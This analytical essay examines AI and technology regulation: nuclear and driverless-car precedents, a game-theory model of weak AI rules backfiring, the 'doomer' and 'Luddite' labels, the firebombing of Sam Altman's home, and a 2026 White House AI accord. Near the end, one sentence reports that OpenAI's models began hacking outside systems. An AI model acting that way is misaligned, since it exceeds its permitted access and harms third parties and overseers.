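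The regulator licensed two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, before the main construction began, under a system meant to prevent changes halfway through. The reactors still finished about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, so stable rules were not enough to keep the project on schedule or within budget. The Shoreham plant on Long Island failed for a different reason. It cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially because state and local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, an objection that better engineering could not have resolved.

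Safety rules made American nuclear power more expensive, and opponents of the Shoreham plant used one to keep it from going into service after it was built. But the evidence does not support blaming the rules for most of the industry's troubles.

### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Both worked under the same state rules, so they are useful to compare.

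On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what it knew by not telling officials about the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

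Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had already begun publishing reports of its crashes. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a typical police report in its first million miles without a human driver. The company kept its permits. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The latest figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas through June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

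| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 or 94 | 7 | 93% fewer |

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from reports that the federal road safety agency requires, which outside researchers can download and check. The figures for human drivers are less certain, because Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of human injury crashes that the agency estimates nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The results also provide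 little evidence about deaths alone. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

Some of this evidence could not have existed before the cars were on the road. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars do better. Requiring that proof before the first driverless trip would have amounted to a ban. California instead issued permits in stages, first for tests with a human behind the wheel, then for tests without one, and finally for service to the public.

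The harm from being too strict can also be estimated in this case. Earlier in 2026, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a regulator who kept the fleet off the road for a year would have allowed about 45 such crashes. Making the same calculation for Cruise's suspension would require knowing how safe Cruise's cars were, which is one reason hiding a crash from the regulator was so serious.

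Regulation only partly explains why Cruise failed and Waymo succeeded. General Motors also cited the time and money needed to compete, and Waymo may just have had better technology. But reporting rules did not stop Waymo from expanding, and cities and customers had more reason to believe the figures it reported under those rules than an advertisement.

### Rules that companies can satisfy

Whether these industries grew depended less on how strict the requirements were than on whether a company could find out what it had to do and then do it. Aviation grew even though airliners face one of the most demanding standards in engineering, while Shoreham failed over an evacuation plan.

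The standard for airliners is hard to meet, but manufacturers know what it is and have accepted ways to show they meet it. American nuclear builders sometimes found that the standard had changed after they had poured the concrete. Drug companies have long known roughly what a convincing trial looks like, but for decades after 1962 they could not know when the FDA would decide on a drug. Target dates for those decisions fixed much of that problem without removing the requirement for evidence.

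California's driverless permits fit this pattern less neatly, since the state required no specific crash rate. It could leave the standard vague because each stage exposed only a limited number of people and officials could suspend a permit within weeks. That approach is much less suitable for irreversible harm.

If supporters of a rule won't support a deadline for deciding whether to approve a product, a critic can reasonably suspect them of using the rule to ban it.

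### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Some AI rules could hold back safety instead of technology. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this possibility in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a mathematical model of two companies that share the revenue from a product. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other turns it into the product, such as a medical chatbot. Each can spend money to make the product safer.

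In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and the revenue equals the safety of the finished product. Each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose they split the revenue equally. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. Without any rule, each company adds safety until the next improvement would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. This happens at 0.25 for each, so the finished product has a safety of 0.5.
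2. The model maker has a reason not to cut corners. If it added nothing, the app builder would still add only 0.25, the product would be half as safe, and the model maker would lose more in revenue than it saved.
3. A regulator now requires finished products to reach 0.49 but requires nothing of the model maker.
4. The model maker can stop spending on safety, because the app builder must bring the product up to 0.49 or abandon it.
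5. The app builder can still make a tiny profit by doing all the work, so it goes ahead. It stops at 0.49 because any more would cost it more than it gained.

The rule has made the product slightly less safe and shifted money from the app builder to the model maker.

| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Final safety | Model maker's profit | App builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
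| Finished product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row is more surprising, because stricter rules on both companies double the product's safety and also raise both companies' profits. The companies could have agreed to this themselves, but each would have been tempted to let the other pay for the safety that brings in their shared revenue. The law removes that temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation is more innocent than Andreessen's story about bootleggers, though both could be true of the same company.

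The model does not show that any actual law has backfired. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that a regulator can measure it and that an app builder can add whatever safety the underlying AI model lacks. That last step may be impossible if the defect is deep inside the AI model. The loss in this example is tiny, and the problem arises only when the requirement on the app builder is below the level the market would have reached anyway.

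Even so, the result means that people who want safety can't assume a weak rule is better than none. It is also a problem for Andreessen's preferred approach of leaving developers alone and policing harmful uses, because weak rules on use backfire in this model.

### Many state laws, and the comparison with medicine and aviation

AI companies complain about the number of rules as well as what they require. In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, a commentary for Fortune, Martin Casado (2024) counted "hundreds of AI-focused bills" in US state legislatures. Casado, an investor at Andreessen's firm, warned that overreach could damage the economy and entrench established companies. He proposed new rules only for "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

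The complaint about hundreds of bills has merit, even though most bills never pass. If ten states each require a slightly different test for the same danger, a company must pay for ten tests, and the public learns little more than it would from one. By contrast, aircraft manufacturers need only one FAA certificate for the whole country, and drug companies need only one FDA approval.

The difficulty of complying with different state rules is a reason to adopt a national standard rather than none. Different state rules also don't always prevent companies from deploying driverless cars. By Waymo's count, about 55% of its driverless miles have been in California, which requires several permits and took Cruise's away. Waymo is based there, though, and the advantages of operating in its home state might have outweighed the burden of getting permits.

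Casado argues for restraint by saying that AI is already "tremendously safe", and his first example is cars that drive more safely than people. The best evidence for that example comes from crash reports that the government required companies to file. Without a similar duty to report failures, nobody could make an equally good case that chatbots or AI agents are safe.

In an October 2026 Financial Times article, one of the researchers known as the "godfathers of AI" argued that AI should be treated like "other critical technologies including medicine, aviation, and nuclear energy" (summarised for Semafor by Rao, 2026, in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*). This is a sensible reply to the view that regulating a technology is hostile to it, since few people think the FAA is hostile to flying. The proposal is incomplete as a policy, because those industries had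 such different experiences with regulation. Regulating AI like airliners might help it to spread, but regulating it like American nuclear power in the 1970s might not.

Drug approval is a good comparison for AI built for a specific task. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a regulator could approve a program for reading chest scans in the same way. The comparison fits a general-purpose chatbot poorly, because people use it for thousands of purposes that no trial could cover. Timing is another difference, since the FDA gives 10 to 12 months as its usual review time and an AI model may be out of date by then.

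After a plane crash, investigators publish what went wrong so that every airline can learn from it. An AI regulator could copy the FAA's reporting and investigation practices now, but there is no accepted test of whether an AI model meets the FAA's one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures. Aircraft engineers can calculate how a design will fail from the behaviour of its parts, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large AI model.

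### Which AI demands are obstruction

"Obstruction" is an accurate word for some safety demands and a misleading one for others.

| Demand | Effect on the pace of AI | What could make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Usually a short delay | A pass mark that keeps rising |
| Outside audit | A short delay if auditors are available | Too few auditors, or no deadline for their report |
| Incident reporting | Almost none | Different forms and definitions in every state |
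| Licensing | A real delay, and some systems never appear | No clear test, or no date for a decision |
| Pause | Stops a defined kind of work, by design | No stated condition for resuming |
| Ban | Stops a kind of system or use, by design | A definition that covers harmless systems |

Judging by the evidence from driverless cars, it is wrong to call incident reporting obstruction. Testing and audits slow a company down a little, but they can speed up adoption if hospitals or cities are waiting for proof before they buy.

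The charge is more serious when applied to licensing. The 1962 drug law is the closest precedent, and even the cautious estimates suggest that it roughly doubled the cost of a new medicine. Supporters of AI licences should expect a real loss of useful products and should explain why the benefit is worth it. Henry Waxman, a congressman who wrote several drug laws, argued that acting against a bad medicine after it is on sale comes too late to protect the people who took it. This argument applies much more to some AI systems than to others, since a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

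A pause or a ban does obstruct technology, so campaigners have to argue that the technology should be stopped. Kelsey's delay of thalidomide was justified even though she could not have known how harmful the drug would prove to be, because the company had not shown that it was safe and patients would have borne the consequences. The case for pausing the most advanced AI has the same form. It is weaker because nobody has yet seen the catastrophe that campaigners fear, but also stronger because other countries' experience might not provide a warning in time.

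Kelsey also told Merrell what its application lacked, so the company could in principle have supplied it. A campaigner who wants a pause "until AI is safe" should likewise say what evidence would end the pause.

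## How the label has shaped debates over regulation

Critics of AI regulation still call its supporters Luddites, but they now also call them "doomers", meaning people who believe AI may cause a catastrophe, and "decels", short for "decelerationists", meaning people who want to slow AI development. "Decel" comes from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and wants people to build AI as fast as possible.

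"Decel" and "doomer" are easier to defend than "Luddite" because neither requires proof that anybody dislikes machines. "Decel" is rude but accurate when applied to someone who wants a pause, and inaccurate when applied to someone who wants companies to report accidents. "Doomer" doesn't indicate a position on policy, since a person can expect a catastrophe and still think that governments would only make it more likely.

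In political debate, people soon use these labels more broadly. Bove (2026), in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*, describes the doomer mindset as the view that unconstrained AI will do humanity more harm than good, perhaps causing society to collapse. Without the reference to collapse, "doomer" would fit the many Americans who told Pew that they expect AI to harm society.

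It is easy to show that politicians and investors use terms like "neo-Luddite", but harder to show that the terms have changed anyone's behavior, and harder still to show that they have changed how a law turned out.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he said wealthy donors had paid to frighten people. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim and the replies to it. The donors mostly belong to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Some of its members think preventing human extinction is the best way to do this.

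Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has also written about AI technopanics. She has mapped hundreds of organisations that worry about extinction from AI, from university laboratories to blogs, and traces much of their money to a few people, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. By her account they have spent more than $1 billion, with Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor. She concludes that the movement is organised from the top down rather than grassroots.

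Her map helps readers judge how many independent voices are calling for a rule. If one donor supports ten organisations and all ten sign a letter, a reader should not count them as ten independent voices. But Sacks went further and said the money had changed public opinion. The $1 billion is poor evidence of this because it covers efforts to study the danger as well as to warn about it. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy pays for technical safety research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

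As evidence that the donations had affected opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have other causes, including differences in what newspapers may print and how freely people answer pollsters. Two months later, Sacks said that optimism about AI is much lower in Western countries generally. To attribute American pessimism to donors, he would have to show either that they had also campaigned effectively in the other Western countries or that pessimism there has a different cause. People can also be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries found strong support for regulating AI in China too.

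Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave the best reply. He told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If an expensive campaign warning of godlike machines had created the public's unease, more people should fear such machines. Adelstein also said that when wealthy people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it"; to treat it as one is the genetic fallacy again. His reply leaves open a weaker charge, that the campaign may have helped turn existing unease into demands for legislation. Someone could test that by comparing what legislators proposed before and after the groups began lobbying them, but Sacks offered no such comparison.

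### Pessimism, state laws and the "Trojan horse"

Sacks changed his argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" to the United States and said he feared a "fit of pessimism" brought on by too much regulation. If the states passed 1,200 different AI laws, he said, the country could lose the AI race to China. Like Atkinson's complaint, this argument is about effects, but it adds competition with China. It is easier to defend than the claim Sacks made in November because it doesn't depend on who funded the warnings about AI.

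His example of too much regulation was Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. As Bove points out, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had also asked for limits on them, and few people would place both men in the same movement. Within the industry, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in November that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves and preferred "responsible and thoughtful regulation".

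The administration had already acted on the same view. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that weakened state rules on AI, saying that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The "doomer" label may not have influenced the order, whose stated reason was the burden of the rules. Trump had favoured deregulation since taking office and might have signed it even if nobody had used the label.

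By August 2026 Sacks had left his post as czar. On the All-In Podcast he attacked even voluntary safety standards, calling them a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. His argument has several steps:

1. Companies agree to voluntary standards and to tests before release.
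2. Congress later makes those standards compulsory.
3. The law applies the same standards to open models, which anyone can download, as to closed ones, which the developer keeps on its own computers.
4. A developer cannot monitor an open model or withdraw it after release, so it cannot meet standards that require this.

Therefore, what began as a voluntary scheme ends by shutting off open models.

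This argument contains no insults and deserves an answer. The second step is plausible, because legislators often turn an industry's own standards into law. The third step is the weakest, because a law could require both open and closed models to pass a test before release but require only closed models to have a withdrawal system. Sacks is right that nobody can recall an open model, but that is also a good reason to test it more carefully before release.

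His fellow podcaster Chamath Palihapitiya added that tight rules would send foreign investment in the United States "off of a cliff", and compared the prospect with China's crackdown on its own technology companies. The effect on investment would depend on the rule, and a crackdown on whole companies is a poor guide to the effects of requiring a test.

### Unlike groups under one word

Applying the same label to Sanders, DeSantis and a researcher who fears extinction obscures what each of them wants. Data centres are the clearest case. Recht (2026) reports in *Less Popular Than Coal* that Americans voted on nearly fifty local measures about building them in November 2026, and that the day after the vote, all of the measures looked likely to limit construction. Opponents mostly complain about utility bills, water use, pollution and noise.

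Recht, a machine-learning researcher, also took the results to mean that Americans "hate" AI and that a data centre is only the visible sign of an unpopular industry. He cites a summer poll in which people preferred a coal plant near their homes to a data centre. He blames the industry for boasting that it will take everyone's jobs, for staff who cheerfully put the chance of killing everybody above 10%, and for its closeness to the Trump administration.

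He may be right about the industry's reputation, but the votes are weak evidence for it. A resident who uses a chatbot every day can still object to a nearby data centre that would raise their electricity bill. The coal comparison is stronger evidence, because coal plants pollute too, but it may reflect how little people expect to gain from a data centre in electricity or jobs. A pollster could separate dislike of AI from dislike of the building by asking about an identical data centre that only stored photographs and bank records.

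The table lists the complaints of various people whom critics describe, or might describe, with these words. The last column shows whether proof that AI systems were safe would satisfy them.

| Group | Main complaint | Would proof of safety be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents opposing a data centre | Bills, water, noise and pollution | No, the building would be the same |
| Supporters of outside audits | Nobody independent has checked the systems | Yes |
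| PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause | Companies are building advanced AI faster than anyone can make it safe | Probably |
| Self-described Luddites | Who owns the machines and whose work they replace | No |
| Violent anti-technology groups | Technology as a whole is a system that enslaves people | No |

A politician who responds to all five with one speech about fear of progress leaves their specific concerns unanswered. Residents want to know who pays for the power lines, while PauseAI wants to know how a company would control a system more capable than its staff. An official who thinks of both as doomers may also misjudge how much support each has, since a voter who opposes a local data centre may not support a worldwide pause.

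The groups sometimes benefit from being confused with one another. Campaigners against advanced AI can cite the data-centre votes as a sign of public support, and residents can bring up extinction to make a planning dispute seem more important. The objection to critics lumping these groups together applies here too.

### Disowning the word in advance

It is well documented that the label leads people who criticise technology to say they are not Luddites. Senator Chris Murphy did so in a speech at Wesleyan University on 24 May 2026. By Salon's account, he had just complained that the economy rewards companies for profit and not for how they treat their workers or what their products do to the community. The Nottingham knitters were angry about something similar. Salon's writer takes Murphy's disclaimer as proof of how well a long smear campaign against the Luddites has worked.

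Open Philanthropy answered Sacks in a similar way. Its spokesperson said that technology and scientific progress "have drastically improved human well-being" before adding that AI "also poses some unprecedented risks". The organisation had good reason to start there, since Sacks had criticised its attitude. But opening with support for technology leaves less room to discuss the danger, and a news story may quote only a sentence or two of the reply.

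It is unclear how much harm this does. Murphy made his criticism anyway, and the disclaimer may have helped by reassuring listeners who would otherwise have stopped paying attention. Any larger harm would come from people who say nothing. A senator might drop a proposal because colleagues could laugh at it or because it is a bad idea, and would give no speech either way, so silence alone is not evidence that the label deters people from proposing regulation.

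Some writers have instead adopted the name. The label can therefore push critics towards either milder or more defiant language, and nobody has counted which is more common.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The language of the debate became more serious after an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the house and set an outer gate on fire, but nobody was injured. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas.

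Prosecutors say the suspect travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). They charged him with federal explosives and firearms offences and with attempted murder under state law. The federal complaint alleges that he was carrying a document about the danger of AI and "our impending extinction", OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports. It also alleges that he had kerosene and a lighter, and had apparently listed the names of other AI chief executives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

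His apparent writings online fit that account. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay from his Substack newsletter that warns of human extinction and praises people willing to kill for their ideas. According to Weiss-Blatt, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the messaging service Discord, a reference to a war in the *Dune* novels in which people destroy thinking machines.

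He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer gave the court a different explanation in May, saying he had acted from "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (Associated Press, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026), and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

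There is considerable evidence that the suspect feared extinction from AI, but it comes mostly from prosecutors and online accounts, and no court had tested it by July. A person can also both fear AI and be psychotic, since an illness can turn a widely held belief into a reason for violence. Early explanations of such attacks are often wrong. Altman at first linked this attack to a critical magazine profile of him that he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew.

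Fortune (2026) called the suspect, who was accused of attempted murder, an "AI doomer" in the web address of its report. The same label is used for researchers who publish forecasts about AI, and the groups that campaign on those forecasts had to answer for the suspect within hours.

PauseAI condemned the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and described its contact with the suspect. He had joined its public Discord server about two years before and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He held no position, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as usually happens with a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

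This account comes from an interested party, but it includes unflattering details about the group. The ambiguous message seems to be one from December 2025 that said, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

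Other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack just as firmly. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing hurts a cause more.

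Being linked to the suspect took time away from at least one group's political work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she then had to divide her time between that work and questions about a man she had never worked with. The article does not report whether any member of Congress cancelled a meeting or changed a position because of the link.

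### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Weiss-Blatt made the charge more carefully to Goldman, saying that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose even when nobody tells them to be violent. She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but thought people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when somebody takes extreme action.

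Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, including the believer's own family, may start to see ordinary moral limits on violence as dispensable. Most people who hold this belief reject that conclusion, because they think violence is wrong or that it would not stop the other companies. But violence could result even if only a few people in a very large audience accept it.

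Weiss-Blatt could also cite an earlier case, from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after callers warned police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it removed both its founders that year. Elmore had earlier expelled them from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in their protests. The groups' rules worked in that they pushed such people out, but this did not make everyone safer if those who left became more extreme.

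Two cases cannot show how much warnings contribute to violence. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and measuring the effect would require knowing whether those who took the warning seriously are more violent than similar people who did not. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found no clear trend of AI-related violence, even though someone in a passing vehicle appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property a few days after the first attack.

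If talk of extinction incites violence, the AI companies have also helped to incite it, because many of the warnings come from them. Altman has said that AI could cause mass destruction, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

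Even if the warnings have the effect Weiss-Blatt describes, they could still be true. A true report that a factory is poisoning a river might lead someone to attack its owner. But speakers would have a duty to be careful, for example by not claiming more certainty than they have and by condemning violence before it happens. Agustín Covarrubias, whose nonprofit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risks, took roughly this position. He thought it wrong to blame AI safety advocates, but said arguments about such high stakes can lead people to extreme action, so advocates must keep working to prevent it.

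Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology violence at the University of Bath, is more worried about the neo-Luddite label than about the warnings it is applied to. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) defines anti-technology extremism by its aim of eradicating technology, which its followers see as a single "mega-machine" that reduces people to cogs. His recent examples include an anarchist group that blacked out part of Berlin by burning power cables. He insists that people who ask for transparency, accountability or regulation are not extremists. He also says that most opposition to data centres has been peaceful, and that nobody should dismiss such concerns as technophobia. He argues that ignoring or suppressing them could increase the risk of violence.

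The distinction is sound, and it resembles the difference between Jerry Mander, who thought no nuclear plant could be a good one, and someone who wants the plant inspected. It is less clear which side the suspect in the attack on Altman belongs on. Lubrano treats the attack as anti-technology extremism, but most of the suspect's writings described in news reports are about extinction by AI, not about getting rid of technology. A person can use violence against one technology without wanting to eradicate the rest.

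Lubrano's claim that dismissing people makes them violent is no better tested than Weiss-Blatt's claim that warnings do. He told Fortune that the Luddites turned to violence because nobody had listened to them. The Nottingham knitters had failed to get satisfaction from their employers, but they had been smashing frames for nearly a year before their committee lobbied Parliament for its bill. PauseAI has a third theory, that violence comes from isolated people who have no peaceful movement to join. This suspect had found two such movements and, if the charges are true, still turned to violence. Lubrano says that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, and without one, all three theories are hard to check.

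Officials have also faced threats and violence in disputes over issues other than human extinction. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The police named no suspect or motive. A Princeton-based group that tracks political violence has counted at least six cases of threats or harassment in a year against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Calling all of this "doomer" violence would attribute a belief about superintelligence to people who may have been angry about a planning decision.

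Some people in the industry also dislike the word. After the attack on Sam Altman, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied publicly that it was bad for debate to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest they should not speak. Duffy adds in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe later read Lehane's full remarks and found them fairer than he had first thought.

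### What experiments show about labels

No published experiment appears to have tested how calling a proposal's supporters Luddites, doomers or decels affects the proposal. Psychologists have tested other labels and personal attacks, with mixed results.

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Michael Wood tested whether calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people less likely to believe it. He asked 150 people to rate how likely various claims were to be true, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some people and "ideas" for others. The label made no difference. He then showed 802 people an invented news story about a political scandal, with or without the phrase, and again found no effect. "Conspiracy theory" might have lost its force through overuse, and "Luddite" is old enough that the same could have happened to it.

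Accusations about motives seem to do more damage. Barnes and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, gave people scientific claims followed by different criticisms. Alleging that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered people's opinion of the claim about as much as criticising the evidence did. Attacks on the scientist's education or general carefulness had little effect. If the same is true of AI, Sacks's story about billionaires' money could harm safety advocates more than calling them backward would.

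A label may also put people off a position by reminding them of a type of person they do not want to be. *The ironic impact of activists* (Bashir et al., 2013) found that people saw typical feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant. They were less willing to associate with such activists, and so less willing to do what the activists recommended. "Luddite" suggests a similar stereotype, of someone who cannot work a telephone, and Murphy's disclaimer can be read as an attempt to escape it.

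The wording of an issue can also affect how some people respond to it. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked Americans whether the phenomenon was happening. Among Republicans, 60% said yes to "climate change" but only 44% to "global warming", while Democrats answered almost identically to both. The name may not explain the whole gap, because the "climate change" question described temperatures changing and the "global warming" question described them going up. The result suggests that a label for AI regulation might affect one party much more than the other, in which case an average over all voters would hide most of the effect.

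The attack on Altman raises the question of whether extremists discredit moderates. The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that they sometimes make the moderate wing of a movement more credible. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experimental support for this from 2,772 people who were given descriptions of imaginary groups. When one group used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because it looked less radical by comparison. This works only if people can tell the groups apart, and using one label for both makes that harder. An attempted killing might also produce much stronger disgust than the radical tactics described in the experiments.

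A simple experiment could test whether the word "Luddite" reduces support for AI regulation. Researchers could give everyone the same proposal for outside audits of AI companies. One group would also read an opponent who calls the supporters Luddites, another would read an opponent who says the audits cost too much, and a third would read no opponent. If support were no lower in the first group than in the third, there would be somewhat less reason to worry about the label. But the experiment would only measure the public's reaction. Legislators and their staff, who decide whether a bill gets a hearing, may worry more about looking foolish.

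### The White House accord

Safety demands stayed on the agenda in Washington in 2025 and 2026, even though people who used the label were close to power. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

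*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies set in early December. Each promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

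Sacks welcomed the accord and said the companies were "accepting responsibility", though five weeks earlier he had warned that voluntary standards were a Trojan horse. Even if he objected only to standards that become law, the danger he described remains, because the accord, as Basu notes, refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, called the accord only "a start", but he also signed it, so his opponents' names for him did not keep him from taking part.

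The accord shows that the label does not make safety demands politically impossible. The administration asked for outside audits, which safety advocates have wanted for years, even though its advisers had blamed "doomers" for distrust and violence.

A demand that succeeds despite being called neo-Luddite does not show that the label had no effect. Suppose a demand would have had a 60% chance of success without the label and had only a 40% chance with it. The label would have cut its chances by a third, but the demand could still have succeeded. One success disproves the claim that demands with this label never succeed, but it does not show how much the label lowers their chances.

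The label might also have changed the form of the accord instead of preventing it. Testing and auditing are among the mildest safety demands, and the companies promised them without accepting any legal penalty for failure. A stronger demand, such as licensing, may have failed because officials thought it sounded like something doomers would want. But other explanations fit just as well. Trump had opposed heavy regulation from the start, the companies preferred promises to laws, and many people reject licensing because of what it would cost.

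It is also impossible to know how the accord would have looked without the events just before it. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and on the day of the signing The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such incidents may have overcome resistance to safety demands that the label had helped create, or the label may have created little resistance in the first place.

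Calls for a slowdown have also continued. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Recht reports that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas in November on a platform that included a moratorium on data centres. Neither case shows how many supporters the label had put off. Researchers would be more likely to find out by asking legislative staff, in confidence, which AI bills they dropped or weakened in these years and why.
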